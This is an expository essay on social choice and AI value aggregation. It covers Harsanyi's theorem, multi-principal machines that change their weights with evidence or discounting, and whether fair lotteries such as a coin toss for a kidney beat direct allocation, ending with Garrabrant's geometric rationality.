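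The essay *Complete Class* reaches the same result from statistics. The original theorem concerns one decision-maker who doesn't know which of several worlds is real. A decision rule is optimal for some assignment of probabilities to the worlds if no other rule does at least as well in every world and better in some. If we replace the worlds with people, the probabilities become weights. In the essay's example, as with the mining company's coin, an even lottery over two lopsided actions beats a weak compromise in every world.

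The gains are easy to see when the resources needed to serve each person vary. Suppose that each day a machine has enough ingredients for 12 slices of cake to one person's taste or 8 to the other's, and that Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the one who could get 12. If the machine divides the ingredients equally every day, each of them gets 6 slices on good days and 4 on bad days, an average of 5. If it maximizes the total number of slices, which requires no randomization, it gives all the ingredients to whoever could get 12 that day, and each of them averages 6.

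A system that passes up gains of this kind isn't necessarily exploitable. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* describes a system that can trade a mushroom for a pepper, and a pepper for two mushrooms. If it refuses both trades, it loses nothing, so nobody can drain its resources, but accepting both would have left it one mushroom richer. The dialogue also gives the example of a market with two traders, which outsiders can't exploit even though it has no single utility function. The case for one weighted sum therefore rests on the wish to collect every available gain.

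Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* objected that the right weights depend on the options available. Suppose Alice and Bob want equal expected amounts of cake from every decision. If the options are 10 slices for Alice or 10 for Bob, they toss a fair coin, which is optimal only if their slices count equally. If the options are 10 slices for Alice or 20 for Bob, they choose Alice with probability 2/3, so that each expects 6.67 slices, which is optimal only if Alice's slices count double. Their rule is Pareto-optimal for each set of options taken separately, but no single pair of weights makes it optimal for both.

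The objection is somewhat weaker once Alice and Bob can plan ahead. If the two sets of options are equally likely, their rule gives each of them an average of 5.83 slices. If they instead counted Alice's slices double throughout, she would receive all 10 slices in the first case, and Bob would receive his 20 with probability 2/3 in the second, for an average of 6.67 slices each. A rule that looks optimal for each decision separately can therefore leave both with less cake over the whole plan.

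The commenters still have a point about method. To find those weights, Alice and Bob had to work out which combinations of outcomes were possible and agree on one of them. By then they had found the policy, and giving the weights to a utility maximizer would only make it repeat the calculation. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't help two people who disagree choose them.

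### When both want the whole cake

The weighted sum looks worst when Alice and Bob each value cake in strict proportion to the amount they get, and there is one cake to divide. If Alice receives a share $s$, the machine maximizes

$$w_A\,s + w_B\,(1-s).$$

It gives the whole cake to Alice or Bob, whichever has the higher weight. With equal weights, every division ties, as every policy did in the two-state problem at the correct multiplier. The machine is then also easy to corrupt, because a benefit worth one crumb would make it give the whole cake to either of them.

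This matters if a merger is supposed to protect both parties. Once Alice and Bob have combined their utilities, the new agent doesn't represent Alice's interests or Bob's separately. They might want it to value fairness between them, but no choice of weights will make it do so. They could toss a coin to decide whose utility it will maximize, but then they would jointly be ranking a lottery above both of its outcomes, which an expected-utility maximizer never does.

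A defender of the weighted sum can accept the coin toss, because Alice and Bob toss the coin before they build the merged agent, and either result gives them an ordinary utility maximizer. They bargain over which point on the Pareto front they want. If the front curves at that point, suitable weights select it without any randomness. If the point lies on a flat stretch of the front, they flip a coin to choose which maximizer to build.

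Real preferences probably show diminishing returns more often than this example suggests. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their share of the cake. With equal weights, the machine splits the cake in half and each person gets a utility of about 0.71, compared with an expected 0.5 if they flipped a coin for the whole cake. Raising Alice's weight to 0.6 raises her share to about 69%. Small changes in the weights now produce moderate changes in the division, and a bribe of one crumb barely affects it.

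In the flat case, Alice and Bob need a coin only if they can't divide what they both want. Because their utilities are linear, cutting the cake in half gives each of them the same expected amount as flipping the coin. The even split maximizes the weighted sum, but so do other divisions, so they have to write the split into their agreement.

The coin toss is also hard to enforce, because the loser gains nothing by keeping the agreement and has an incentive to break it. Expected utilities calculated before the toss don't remove that incentive. Alice and Bob could toss a new coin for each decision, so that the loser of one toss could still hope to win the next. But separate tosses can ruin plans that depend on consistent choices, as they did at the two junctions.

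If the principals are themselves machines, they may be able to make the agreement binding. Both could watch the construction of a new machine that runs the agreed program, hand over their resources to it and shut themselves down, so that neither is left to renege. This works best if each machine's goals are written out, because the parties can't be sure what they are merging if the goals are encoded in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

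Parties have an incentive to cheat even when their goals can be read. If the agreement gives more cake to someone who becomes very angry without it, a party gains by claiming to be that kind of person, or by becoming one before the inspection. Under the rule "I cut, you choose", neither party has to report utilities. Alice can guarantee herself what she considers half the cake's value by cutting it into two pieces she values equally, and Bob can take the piece he prefers.

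That protection can be wasteful. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes only chocolate, Bob likes only vanilla, and neither knows the other's taste. Alice may cut it so that each piece has equal amounts of both flavours, so each gets half of what they could have had. A machine that had their true utilities would give Alice all the chocolate and Bob all the vanilla. The weighted sum is therefore clearly better if the parties can trust each other's reports. Otherwise, accepting some waste may be reasonable.

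Another proposal replaces averaging with multiplication. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and measure its welfare with a logarithmic score. They prove that averaging the agents' distributions, as a lottery over policies does, can never make every agent strictly better off. Multiplying the distributions and rescaling can, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. The result depends on the logarithmic score, since a lottery can still beat multiplication on expected totals, as it did for the mining company when the compromise was poor.

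### A bet on the colour of the cake

Harsanyi's theorem also fails when the principals disagree about the facts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares about its colour. But Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

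The robot could follow a plan that gives Alice the whole cake if the cake is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice and Bob each then expect $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer this plan to a guaranteed half, although both value half the cake more than a 50% chance of all of it.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Combined total if they shared one probability of red |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
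| Toss a coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Bet on the colour | 27 | 27 | 30 |

A machine that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake cannot match the bet. Let $r$ be Alice's weight and $1-r$ Bob's. Giving the whole cake to Alice is then worth $30r$, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth $30(1-r)$. These values don't depend on the cake's colour, so whatever the colour, the machine gives the cake to Bob if $r$ is below 1/3, splits it if $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice if $r$ is above 2/3.

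Critch and Russell show that the machine can't reproduce the bet by letting the colour decide between equally good options. At $r = 1/3$, the tie is between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice never gets more than half, and her expected utility is at most 20. At $r = 2/3$, the same is true of Bob. The bet requires the machine to choose between giving the whole cake to Alice and giving it all to Bob, and those two options never tie for best.

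To reproduce the bet, the weights have to change with the evidence. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, at each step, it maximizes a sum in which principal $j$ has the weight

$$w_j \times P_j(\text{observations so far}).$$

Here $P_j$ is the probability of those observations under principal $j$'s own beliefs, given the actions the machine took. The machine also has to use each principal's own beliefs to predict how well an action will serve that principal.

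Suppose the weights start equal and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27 in the weighted sum, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it to Bob is worth 3. If the cake is green, the weights and the result are reversed.

Smaller disagreements can add up. If Alice and Bob had put the chance of red at 60% and 40%, the machine would split a red cake, since $0.6 \times 30$ is only 18. But two independent observations, each 60% likely in Alice's view and 40% likely in Bob's, would raise the ratio of their weights to 2.25 to 1. That exceeds the 2-to-1 ratio at which Alice gets the whole cake. A principal who is slightly better at predicting the world can therefore take over a shared machine after enough evidence, even if the evidence is irrelevant to what either principal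 wants.

Constant weights still work when they are applied to the machine's whole policy. If the machine chooses its policy before seeing the cake, and scores each policy for each principal by that principal's own beliefs, then with equal weights the bet totals 54 and the split totals 40. Critch and Russell's proof assumes that the machine may choose among policies by lottery at the start. The resulting machine acts like a single decision-maker who is unsure whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs about the world are correct and updates by Bayes' rule.

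*Complete Class* describes the arrangement as a market where people bet their votes instead of their money. It compares this with futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to vote on values and bet on beliefs. Under futarchy, someone who loses a bet keeps an equal vote, whereas Critch and Russell's machine takes away the loser's influence. *Complete Class* concedes that this would be a harsh system of government and that real people would not want to stake their whole share of influence.

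A stronger objection is that the benefit comes entirely from the disagreement. Alice and Bob cannot both be right to expect 27. If the cake is equally likely to be either colour, each has an expected utility of 15, the same as with the coin. If it is 90% likely to be red, Alice has 27 and Bob has 3. Whatever the probability of red, their expected utilities add up to 30 under the bet and 40 under the split. Someone who knew the true odds would see them give up a good compromise because at least one of them is badly mistaken.

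Pitis makes the related criticism that such arrangements can be socially worse when the machine has better information than its principals, and suggests trying to reconcile the probabilities first. Critch and Russell also say their result requires that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. If hearing Bob's view led Alice to doubt hers, the bet would become less attractive and might disappear.

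The bet has the same enforcement problem as the coin. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob has nothing left to gain from the agreement, and Critch and Russell accept that the benefits depend on the principals being willing to honour it after the bets are settled. They have in mind countries that would jointly own a powerful AI system and might otherwise race to build their own. A country that had lost most of its influence over the shared system through bad predictions would have a strong motive to leave.

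### What a single reward can express

Harsanyi's theorem has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if a rule for trading off several rewards is equivalent to maximizing a single reward that depends only on the current state and action, the rule must rank policies by a weighted sum of the original rewards.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to put all policies in the right order. This is stricter than requiring only that the right policy be optimal, which some reward can achieve for any deterministic memoryless policy. They prefer the stricter test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

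Several natural goals fail the test, except in trivial cases:

- maximizing the lowest of the expected rewards
- putting one reward first and using the next only to break ties
- reaching a minimum on one reward and then maximizing another
- meeting as many of a set of thresholds as possible

The mining company's coin shows why the first of these fails. An even mixture of A and B is better than either alone when judged by the lower expected score. But under any single reward, the mixture's value is the average of the values of A and B, so it can't exceed both. This argument doesn't apply when one reward is the lowest under every policy, because the others then never matter.

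Skalse and Abate suggest as an intuition that a policy maximizing the lowest of several rewards may need to remember how much of each it has collected. That fits an objective based on the lowest total in each run, but their formal definition uses the lowest expected total, which a policy can maximize without memory in a finite process. Their proof doesn't depend on the intuition.

The result resembles Harsanyi's but does not follow directly from it. Harsanyi's theorem applies to preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. A decision process can have infinitely many possible histories, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them. Skalse and Abate note that Harsanyi's theorem can fail in general under those conditions, so they needed a separate proof for decision processes.

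### Principals with different patience

Pitis shows that even a weighted sum of objectives may not be expressible as a single ordinary reward if the objectives have different discount factors. In the leading example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day and has a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. Work is worth 0.3 a day and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values with equal weights.

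| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---:|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

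Pitis proves that this is a general problem. The assumptions are Harsanyi's axioms, the weaker unanimity condition about indifference, and *dynamic consistency*, which requires the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions to match its preferences tomorrow. Together with two technical conditions, these rule out any aggregate that ignores the past, unless all the objectives have the same discount factor. This is because fixed weights would force the aggregate to discount at both the first objective's rate and the second's.

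As with Critch and Russell's robot, the solution is to let the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day in the example, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, and playing for one more day first is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.7 = 2.68$, so the agent starts work as planned.

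This is easy to build, because the machine has to store only one extra number per objective. But it favours patient principals. The weight on play, relative to work, falls to 5/9 of its previous value each day and is down to about 5% after five days. If the two objectives belonged to an impatient person and a patient one who shared a robot, the patient one would soon control nearly all its decisions. The impatient person would have agreed to that at the start, in return for getting their way on the first day.

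Pitis also worries that the preferences held on the first day would govern the agent forever, even if its principals later changed their minds. One remedy is to reset the weights at regular intervals, but the agent then plays again after every reset. Pitis prefers *historical discounting*, in which the influence of old weights fades gradually. If it fades slowly enough, the agent in the original example still plays once and then works, and can also adapt to new preferences. However, this method departs slightly from dynamic consistency.

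### When unanimity holds only roughly

Real groups are unlikely to satisfy Harsanyi's conditions exactly, which would be a serious weakness if a tiny violation could make the group's utility look nothing like a weighted sum. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that it can't. Suppose that whenever everyone finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, the group's utility satisfies

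$$U(x) \ge U(y) - \varepsilon.$$

The group may then go against a unanimous view, but by at most $\varepsilon$. Nascimento shows that some weighted sum with non-negative weights, plus a constant, stays within $\varepsilon/2$ of the group's utility for every prospect, and that the converse also holds. On a scale from 0 to 1, violations of at most 0.1 keep the group's utility within 0.05 of such a sum. If $\varepsilon$ is as large as the whole scale, the condition rules out nothing.

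The result concerns utilities, and a small difference in utility can still change behaviour completely when options are nearly tied. Suppose Alice and Bob each value a cake in strict proportion to their share. With equal weights, every division has a group utility of 0.5. If the designers add a bonus of 0.01 for an exactly equal split, the machine always cuts the cake in half, and an extra crumb is no longer enough to make it choose another division. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between half the cake and a coin flip for all of it, but the machine prefers the split by 0.01, so the violation is also 0.01. The machine's utility stays within 0.005 of a weighted sum, so a firm rule of equal shares requires only a small departure from Harsanyi's conditions.

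Nascimento also considers groups whose members disagree about probabilities. Philippe Mongin had shown that if such a group requires exact unanimity and its members' tastes and beliefs are varied enough, it cannot compromise and has to adopt one person's tastes and one person's beliefs. If the group requires only approximate unanimity and its members have nearly the same tastes, it can average their beliefs.

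For people whose tastes differ more, Nascimento applies approximate unanimity to tastes only where everyone agrees on the probabilities, and uses a separate condition for beliefs. The group's tastes are then close to a weighted sum of the members' tastes, and its probabilities are close to a weighted average of theirs. A robot built this way could average Alice's and Bob's beliefs and put the chance of a red cake at 50%. With equal weights, it would value the bet at 30 and the split at 40, so it would cut the cake in half, although both principals would have preferred to bet.

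## One indivisible good, two claimants: is a fair lottery better?

Alice and Bob could each take half the cake, but some goods are useless when divided. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe a hospital with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should draw lots.

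In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind to attack Harsanyi's theorem. He argued that a fair lottery is better than giving the good to either person outright. If he is right, a group can reasonably prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes, which is impossible if the group ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

### The axiom that rules out the coin

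The two patients, Ann and Bob, each get a utility of 1 from receiving the kidney and 0 otherwise. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, adds up the utilities with equal weights. The total is 1 + 0 if Ann gets the kidney, 0 + 1 if Bob does, and ½ + ½ if a fair coin decides. All three totals are 1, so the planner has no reason to toss the coin. Unequal weights would only favour one patient outright, as they did with the cake.

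Diamond blamed the independence axiom, which Harsanyi applied to the group as well as to its members. In full, it requires that for any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$, and any probability $\alpha$ above zero,

$$p \succsim q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \alpha p + (1-\alpha)\,r \;\succsim\; \alpha q + (1-\alpha)\,r,$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". In other words, mixing the same third lottery into both options can't change which is better.

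Let $p$ be giving the kidney to Ann and $q$ giving it to Bob, and suppose the planner is indifferent between them. Mixing $p$ evenly with itself gives $p$, and mixing $q$ evenly with $p$ gives a fair coin flip between Ann and Bob. By the axiom, the planner must be indifferent between these two mixtures, so the coin flip is exactly as good as giving the kidney to Ann.

A planner who dislikes unequal outcomes runs into the same problem. Suppose they subtract 0.3 from an outcome's score whenever one person gets everything. Both awards then score 0.7, and so does the coin flip, because it always leads to one of them. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* points out that five leading models of people's concern for fairness all fail to capture the value of fair chances when they are extended to lotteries using expected utility theory.

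The axiom is still hard to give up. In one of Segal's examples, a game-show host tosses a coin. On heads, a charity gives a million dollars to the schools of one of two counties, and on tails the contestant wins whatever is in a locked box. A contestant who doesn't care which county benefits has no reason to care which county's version of the game they play, whatever is in the box. Only one side of the coin can come up, so the donation and the box can't affect each other. Mixing goods is different because someone who likes wine and steak equally can have them together, and may prefer some of each.

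This reasoning is hard to apply to Diamond's example because Bob's complaint is about something that didn't happen. He ends up without a kidney whether he loses a lottery or the hospital simply picks Ann, but in the second case he never had a chance of getting one.

People also break the axiom when fairness isn't at stake. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a sure million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Yet the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options. The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* argues that this pattern is rational because the removed 89% chance had been part of a guarantee. The pattern shows only that the axiom describes people badly, not whether a hospital should follow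 it.

### What the coin might be for

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) explains the philosopher John Broome's argument for lotteries, which is based on claims. A patient has a claim to the kidney if the hospital owes it to them as a matter of fairness. If Ann and Bob have equal claims, giving the kidney to Ann without a lottery overrides Bob's. A chance of the kidney gives him a "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to getting it. If the claims differ in strength, Broome would weight the lottery to match.

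Segal summarizes two replies from Harsanyi. The first is that flipping a coin doesn't make the two people more equal, since one still ends up with the good and the other with nothing. The second is that nothing obliges the planner to follow the result.

Diamond could accept the first point, because Diamond's argument was about chances. That point is decisive only for someone who already thinks that only outcomes matter. The second point addresses the feeling that a coin spares the planner a terrible decision. Harsanyi is right that it doesn't, since a planner who obeys the coin has still chosen to obey it. But this is no objection to a planner who tosses the coin for the patients' sake and intends to respect the result.

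Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, suspects that people like the coin for reasons that Harsanyi could accept. Ann and Bob may care how the hospital decides, so that losing a public toss hurts less than being passed over. The coin is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased official from favouring a friend. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The American judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots, both for fairness and to prevent favouritism.

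To set these reasons aside, Peitler imagines an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. It also helps to suppose that the toss causes a slight delay, which reduces the kidney's value from 1 to 0.99. A planner who used the coin only to break ties will then stop using it. One who still wants to toss it in secret prefers the lottery to giving the kidney directly to either claimant.

### A welfare function that prefers mixing

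Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, worked out what such a planner's preferences would look like. They keep most of Harsanyi's assumptions. Each individual still maximizes expected utility. The group still has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of lotteries, and still respects unanimous preferences. Only the group's independence axiom goes, and two conditions replace it:

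- **Mixture symmetry.** If the group is indifferent between two options, it doesn't matter which of them gets the better odds. A lottery that favours Ann by two to one is as good as one that favours Bob by two to one.
- **Randomization preference.** If the group is indifferent between two options but some members prefer one and some the other, an even lottery between them is strictly better than either.

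They prove that these conditions hold exactly when the group ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities, which is a sum of multiples of the utilities, their squares and their products. The function must rise with each person's utility and be strictly quasi-concave, which means that the point halfway between two equally good points is better than both.

The link between quadratics and coins is easy to see. As the probability $\alpha$ of one option rises from 0 to 1, the expected utilities move along a straight line, and a quadratic function traces a parabola over a straight line. If the two options are equally good, the parabola has the same height at both ends, so welfare has the form

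$$W = c + k\,\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

This is the same for $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, which is mixture symmetry. Strict quasi-concavity makes $k$ positive, so the curve peaks at an even chance. Under Harsanyi's axioms, $k$ is zero and the curve is flat.

The simplest example is to multiply the two patients' expected utilities. Giving the kidney to Ann scores 1 × 0 = 0, giving it to Bob scores 0 × 1 = 0, and the fair coin scores ½ × ½ = ¼. A lottery with odds of two to one scores 2/9 whichever patient it favours. The planner must take expectations before multiplying, because one patient always ends up with 0, which makes the product of the actual utilities 0 under any lottery.

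The plain product goes too far, however. It gives a score of 0 to handing Ann the kidney and also to throwing the kidney away, which breaks the unanimity condition. Epstein and Segal avoid this by putting every utility above zero. They also give a more flexible family of functions, which for two people is

$$W = A\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2) + 2u_1u_2, \qquad 0 \le A < 1.$$

At $A = 1$, this is the square of total utility, which ranks options the same way Harsanyi's sum does. Lower values of $A$ put more weight on equal prospects. With $A = 0.5$, wasting the kidney scores 0, giving it to either patient scores 0.5, and flipping a coin scores 0.75.

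This planner would also accept some loss of the kidney's value in order to toss the coin. With $A = 0.5$, tossing is still better as long as the loss is less than about 18%. With the plain product, the planner would toss even if almost none of the kidney's value remained. Anyone who finds 18% too high can choose an $A$ closer to 1, but any $A$ below 1 means accepting some loss, whichever patient wins, in return for equal chances.

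Peitler regards that as irrational. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard account of how two parties divide the gains from an agreement, also maximizes the product, and Peitler criticizes it for requiring a strict preference for the coin. Peitler's alternative sets each party's utility to 0 if they fail to agree and 1 at their best possible result, then adds the two. It satisfies an axiom called "no benefit of randomization", under which an option that is best when lotteries are forbidden must still be among the best when they are allowed. For the kidney, all three options again score 1, so Peitler's arbitrator may toss a coin but gains nothing by it.

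### The parent who keeps tossing

The economist Mark Machina restated Diamond's problem with a parent who has one treat and two children. The parent strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Suppose Ann wins the toss. The parent can now give her the treat or toss again, and the reason for the first toss seems to apply equally to a second, so a parent who paid a penny for each toss could go on paying forever.

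*On The Independence Axiom* traces the general problem to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that dynamic consistency (sticking to the original plan) and *consequentialism* (in decision theory, making each choice based only on what can still happen) together imply the independence axiom. A parent who rejects independence therefore has to give up one of the two, and giving up dynamic consistency leads to the endless tossing.

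Epstein and Segal give up consequentialism. The children had equal claims before the toss, but once Bob has had his chance and lost, their claims are no longer equal and the parent should give Ann the treat. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson calculate what happens if the parent gives Bob the treat on tails but tosses again on heads. Bob's overall chance is then three quarters and Ann's is one quarter, so the product of their expected utilities falls from 1/4 to 3/16.

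That calculation assumes that the parent would have respected a win for Bob. If the parent would toss again whoever won, the chances stay equal, but the extra toss achieves nothing. A parent who always tossed again would never give the treat to anyone. Either way, a parent who counts past chances has no reason to pay for a second toss.

Past chances can also affect other decisions. In an example from Epstein and Segal, a planner has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to divide between two people. Health adds 10 to a person's utility. One unit of money adds 2, and both together add 3. A planner who maximizes the product of expected utilities should toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then 7, and the product is 49.

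Suppose the first person wins. A planner who now starts afresh breaks the original plan and gives the loser all the money, because this raises the product of their utilities from 12 × 2 = 24 to 10 × 3 = 30. Epstein and Segal's planner still counts the outcome in which the coin landed the other way. Giving the loser all the money now would leave the two people with average utilities of 6 and 7.5 across both outcomes. The product of these averages is 45, compared with 49 under the original plan, so this planner keeps the plan.

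This is consistent, but it can look harsh. Someone who arrived after the toss would see a sick person and a healthy person with one unit of money each, and a planner who refused to move any of it because the sick person could have been the healthy one.

It is also unclear how far back the planner should look. Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If chance has already distributed talents and illnesses, perhaps no further lottery is needed. Epstein and Segal reply that nature's lottery can count as the fair one. Suppose surgeons could swap organs between people without cost or risk. When someone's organ failed, society could either do nothing or force a randomly chosen person to swap with them. A utilitarian planner would be indifferent, but Epstein and Segal's planner would oppose the swap because the lottery has already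 taken place.

That seems the right answer about organs, but it doesn't follow from the theory alone. Epstein and Segal say their model leaves open when the counting starts and what weights people have at that point. Someone who starts counting at birth might think Ann and Bob have already had their draw, while someone who starts when the kidney arrives will think they haven't. The theory has opposite implications for the toss under these two starting points, and choosing between them requires a reason from outside the theory.

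### Making fairness part of the outcome

Broome and others keep the independence axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney because the hospital picked her". If a fair procedure adds 0.1 to the value of the result, the coin toss is worth 1.1 and a direct award is worth 1. Preferring the toss doesn't violate the axiom, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two direct awards. Machina's parent also stops after one toss, since a second toss can't make the result fairer.

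One difficulty is that this could defend almost any pattern of choices. Fleurbaey (2006) notes in *Assessing risky social decisions* that the axiom rules out little once outcomes may include the history that led to them. The Allais chooser, for example, could say that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a sure million.

Another problem with redescribing the outcomes is that the usual axioms require the planner to rank every lottery over them, including one that yields a given outcome for certain. No policy can guarantee that Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss that Bob might have won, so the planner would have to rank a self-contradictory option. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the details of outcomes matter, but say that defenders of this approach must still show exactly how to redescribe outcomes without contradiction.

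They propose treating chances as goods in themselves. If a 50% chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient, and this is more than half the value of the kidney, then a coin flip has a total value of 1.2 and is better than giving the kidney to either patient outright. An ordinary sum of what people's prospects are worth to them can therefore favour a lottery.

The same reasoning can also count against the coin toss. Suppose Ann and Bob dislike risk so much that each values a 50% chance of getting the kidney only a quarter as much as getting it for certain. The toss then has a total value of 0.5, compared with 1 for giving the kidney directly to either patient. A planner who cares only about the total should therefore choose one of them without a toss.

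Bradley and Stefánsson derive a general condition under which the lottery is better only if the planner's dislike of inequality outweighs the claimants' dislike of risk. Suppose the planner thinks that $100 for one person and nothing for the other is only as good as $40 each. If Ann and Bob would each value an even chance of the $100 at $50, the lottery is better than giving the money to one of them. If they would each value it at $30, the lottery is worse. Diamond's judgment therefore depends on facts about the people involved. Bradley and Stefánsson admit, however, that their theory allows so many attitudes to chance that it may need further restrictions.

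### A winner whose name nobody can read

Fleurbaey defends judging lotteries by their final outcomes alone. If a device that selects the winner has that person's name written on it, an impartial planner who reads the name thinks that using the device is as good as giving that person the kidney outright. Covering the name should make no difference. A coin is much like the covered device, because the way it leaves the hand already determines how it will land. On this view, the toss only gives both patients the illusion that they could win.

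Fleurbaey adds that replacing the coin with a truly random device would change nothing in practice. One patient will still win and the other lose, and an impartial planner doesn't need to know which. If someone who knew the result would see no advantage in the coin, a planner who doesn't know it should follow that person's judgment.

Fleurbaey's argument is weakest where it assumes that someone who would be indifferent whichever name is written must also be indifferent when nobody can read the name. Diamond's example challenges this inference. An observer who knows the result has no chances left to consider, so asking what that observer would choose leaves out the point in dispute. The argument is more persuasive as a warning that a coin's fairness may lie only in what people don't know.

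Final outcomes do capture something that the product of expected utilities misses. Fleurbaey compares a sure award and a fair toss with a third lottery, in which both people win or both lose:

| Lottery | Sum of expected utilities | Product of expected utilities | Expected utility of whoever ends up worse off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ann always wins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin picks Ann or Bob | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
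| A coin decides whether both win or both lose | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Fleurbaey thinks that, intuitively, each lottery is better than the one above it. The sum is the same for all of them. The product leaves out the advantage of sharing the same fate, and the last column leaves out the advantage of having a chance. Adding the last two columns gives the intuitive order, and some economists have proposed such criteria, which combine fair prospects and fair results.

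Fleurbaey prefers to judge by final outcomes and count the hope people have while they wait. Suppose the value of a life is the average of a person's expected utility before the draw and their actual utility after it. The worse-off person then has 0 if Ann always wins, 0.25 if a coin picks one of them, and an expected 0.5 if they share the same fate. This also gives the intuitive order. It oddly implies that the hospital should toss the coin as late as possible so that the hope lasts longer, though Fleurbaey doesn't find that absurd.

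A random draw can also show that Ann won by chance and not because she is the niece of the king's butler, to use Fleurbaey's example. Both benefits would be lost if an honest planner tossed the coin without the patients ever knowing.

### Lotteries over policies

The same disagreements arise when the planner chooses between whole policies. Suppose policy A serves Ann, policy B serves Bob, and the two are equally good overall. Harsanyi and Peitler would allow an unbiased planner to toss a coin, but not to strictly prefer tossing it over simply picking a policy when nobody cares about the procedure itself. Fleurbaey agrees about a secret toss, but would prefer a public one if it gave people real hope or kept the planner honest.

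For Epstein and Segal, the lottery is strictly better than either policy, even if nobody knows about it, and is worth some sacrifice. Broome's approach can also support the lottery, but under it the planner is not ranking a mixture above everything in it, because "A, chosen fairly" is a different outcome from "A". Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to describe the case this way or give up the axiom, since the planner can value equal chances either way.

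As with the mining company, a planner who strictly prefers the coin to either A or B will still prefer a good enough compromise to the coin. Epstein and Segal point out that their planner never needs to randomize when people can share ordinary goods and dislike risk, because the utilities available without lotteries then form a convex set. With a cake to divide, the product is highest when Ann and Bob each get half.

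## An agent divided between two values

Values inside one agent can compete much as Ann and Bob compete for a kidney. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) describes an agent in which two thirds wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games.

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent works on saving the world instead of playing, and score each value by the chance that the agent acts on it. The weighted sum is

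$$\tfrac23\,p + \tfrac13\,(1-p) = \tfrac13 + \tfrac13\,p,$$

which rises with $p$, so the agent always works and never plays. It would do the same if the shares were 51% and 49%.

The agent could instead act on one value chosen at random, with odds of two to one. This gives the smaller value its share but ignores any option that serves both. If the agent could make a video game that helps to save the world, satisfying each value to a degree of 0.9, it would never do so by choosing randomly between working and playing. Garrabrant prefers to let the two values bargain. When the agent can only work or play, bargaining leads to the same two-to-one odds, but it would select a combined option if there were one.

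### The geometric expectation

An ordinary expectation multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. A *geometric expectation* raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

$$G = x_1^{w_1} x_2^{w_2} \cdots x_n^{w_n}, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1.$$

With equal weights on scores of 1 and 4, the ordinary expectation is 2.5 and the geometric one is 2. If any value with a positive weight scores 0, the geometric expectation is 0.

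| Chance of working | Weighted sum | Geometric expectation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0 |

$G$ is largest at $p = 2/3$. A small increase in $p$ raises the logarithm of $G$ at a rate of $\tfrac23/p$ through the first value and lowers it at a rate of $\tfrac13/(1-p)$ through the second, and these rates are equal at that point. Whenever two values favor opposite options, $G$ is largest when the probability of choosing each option equals the share of the value that favors it.

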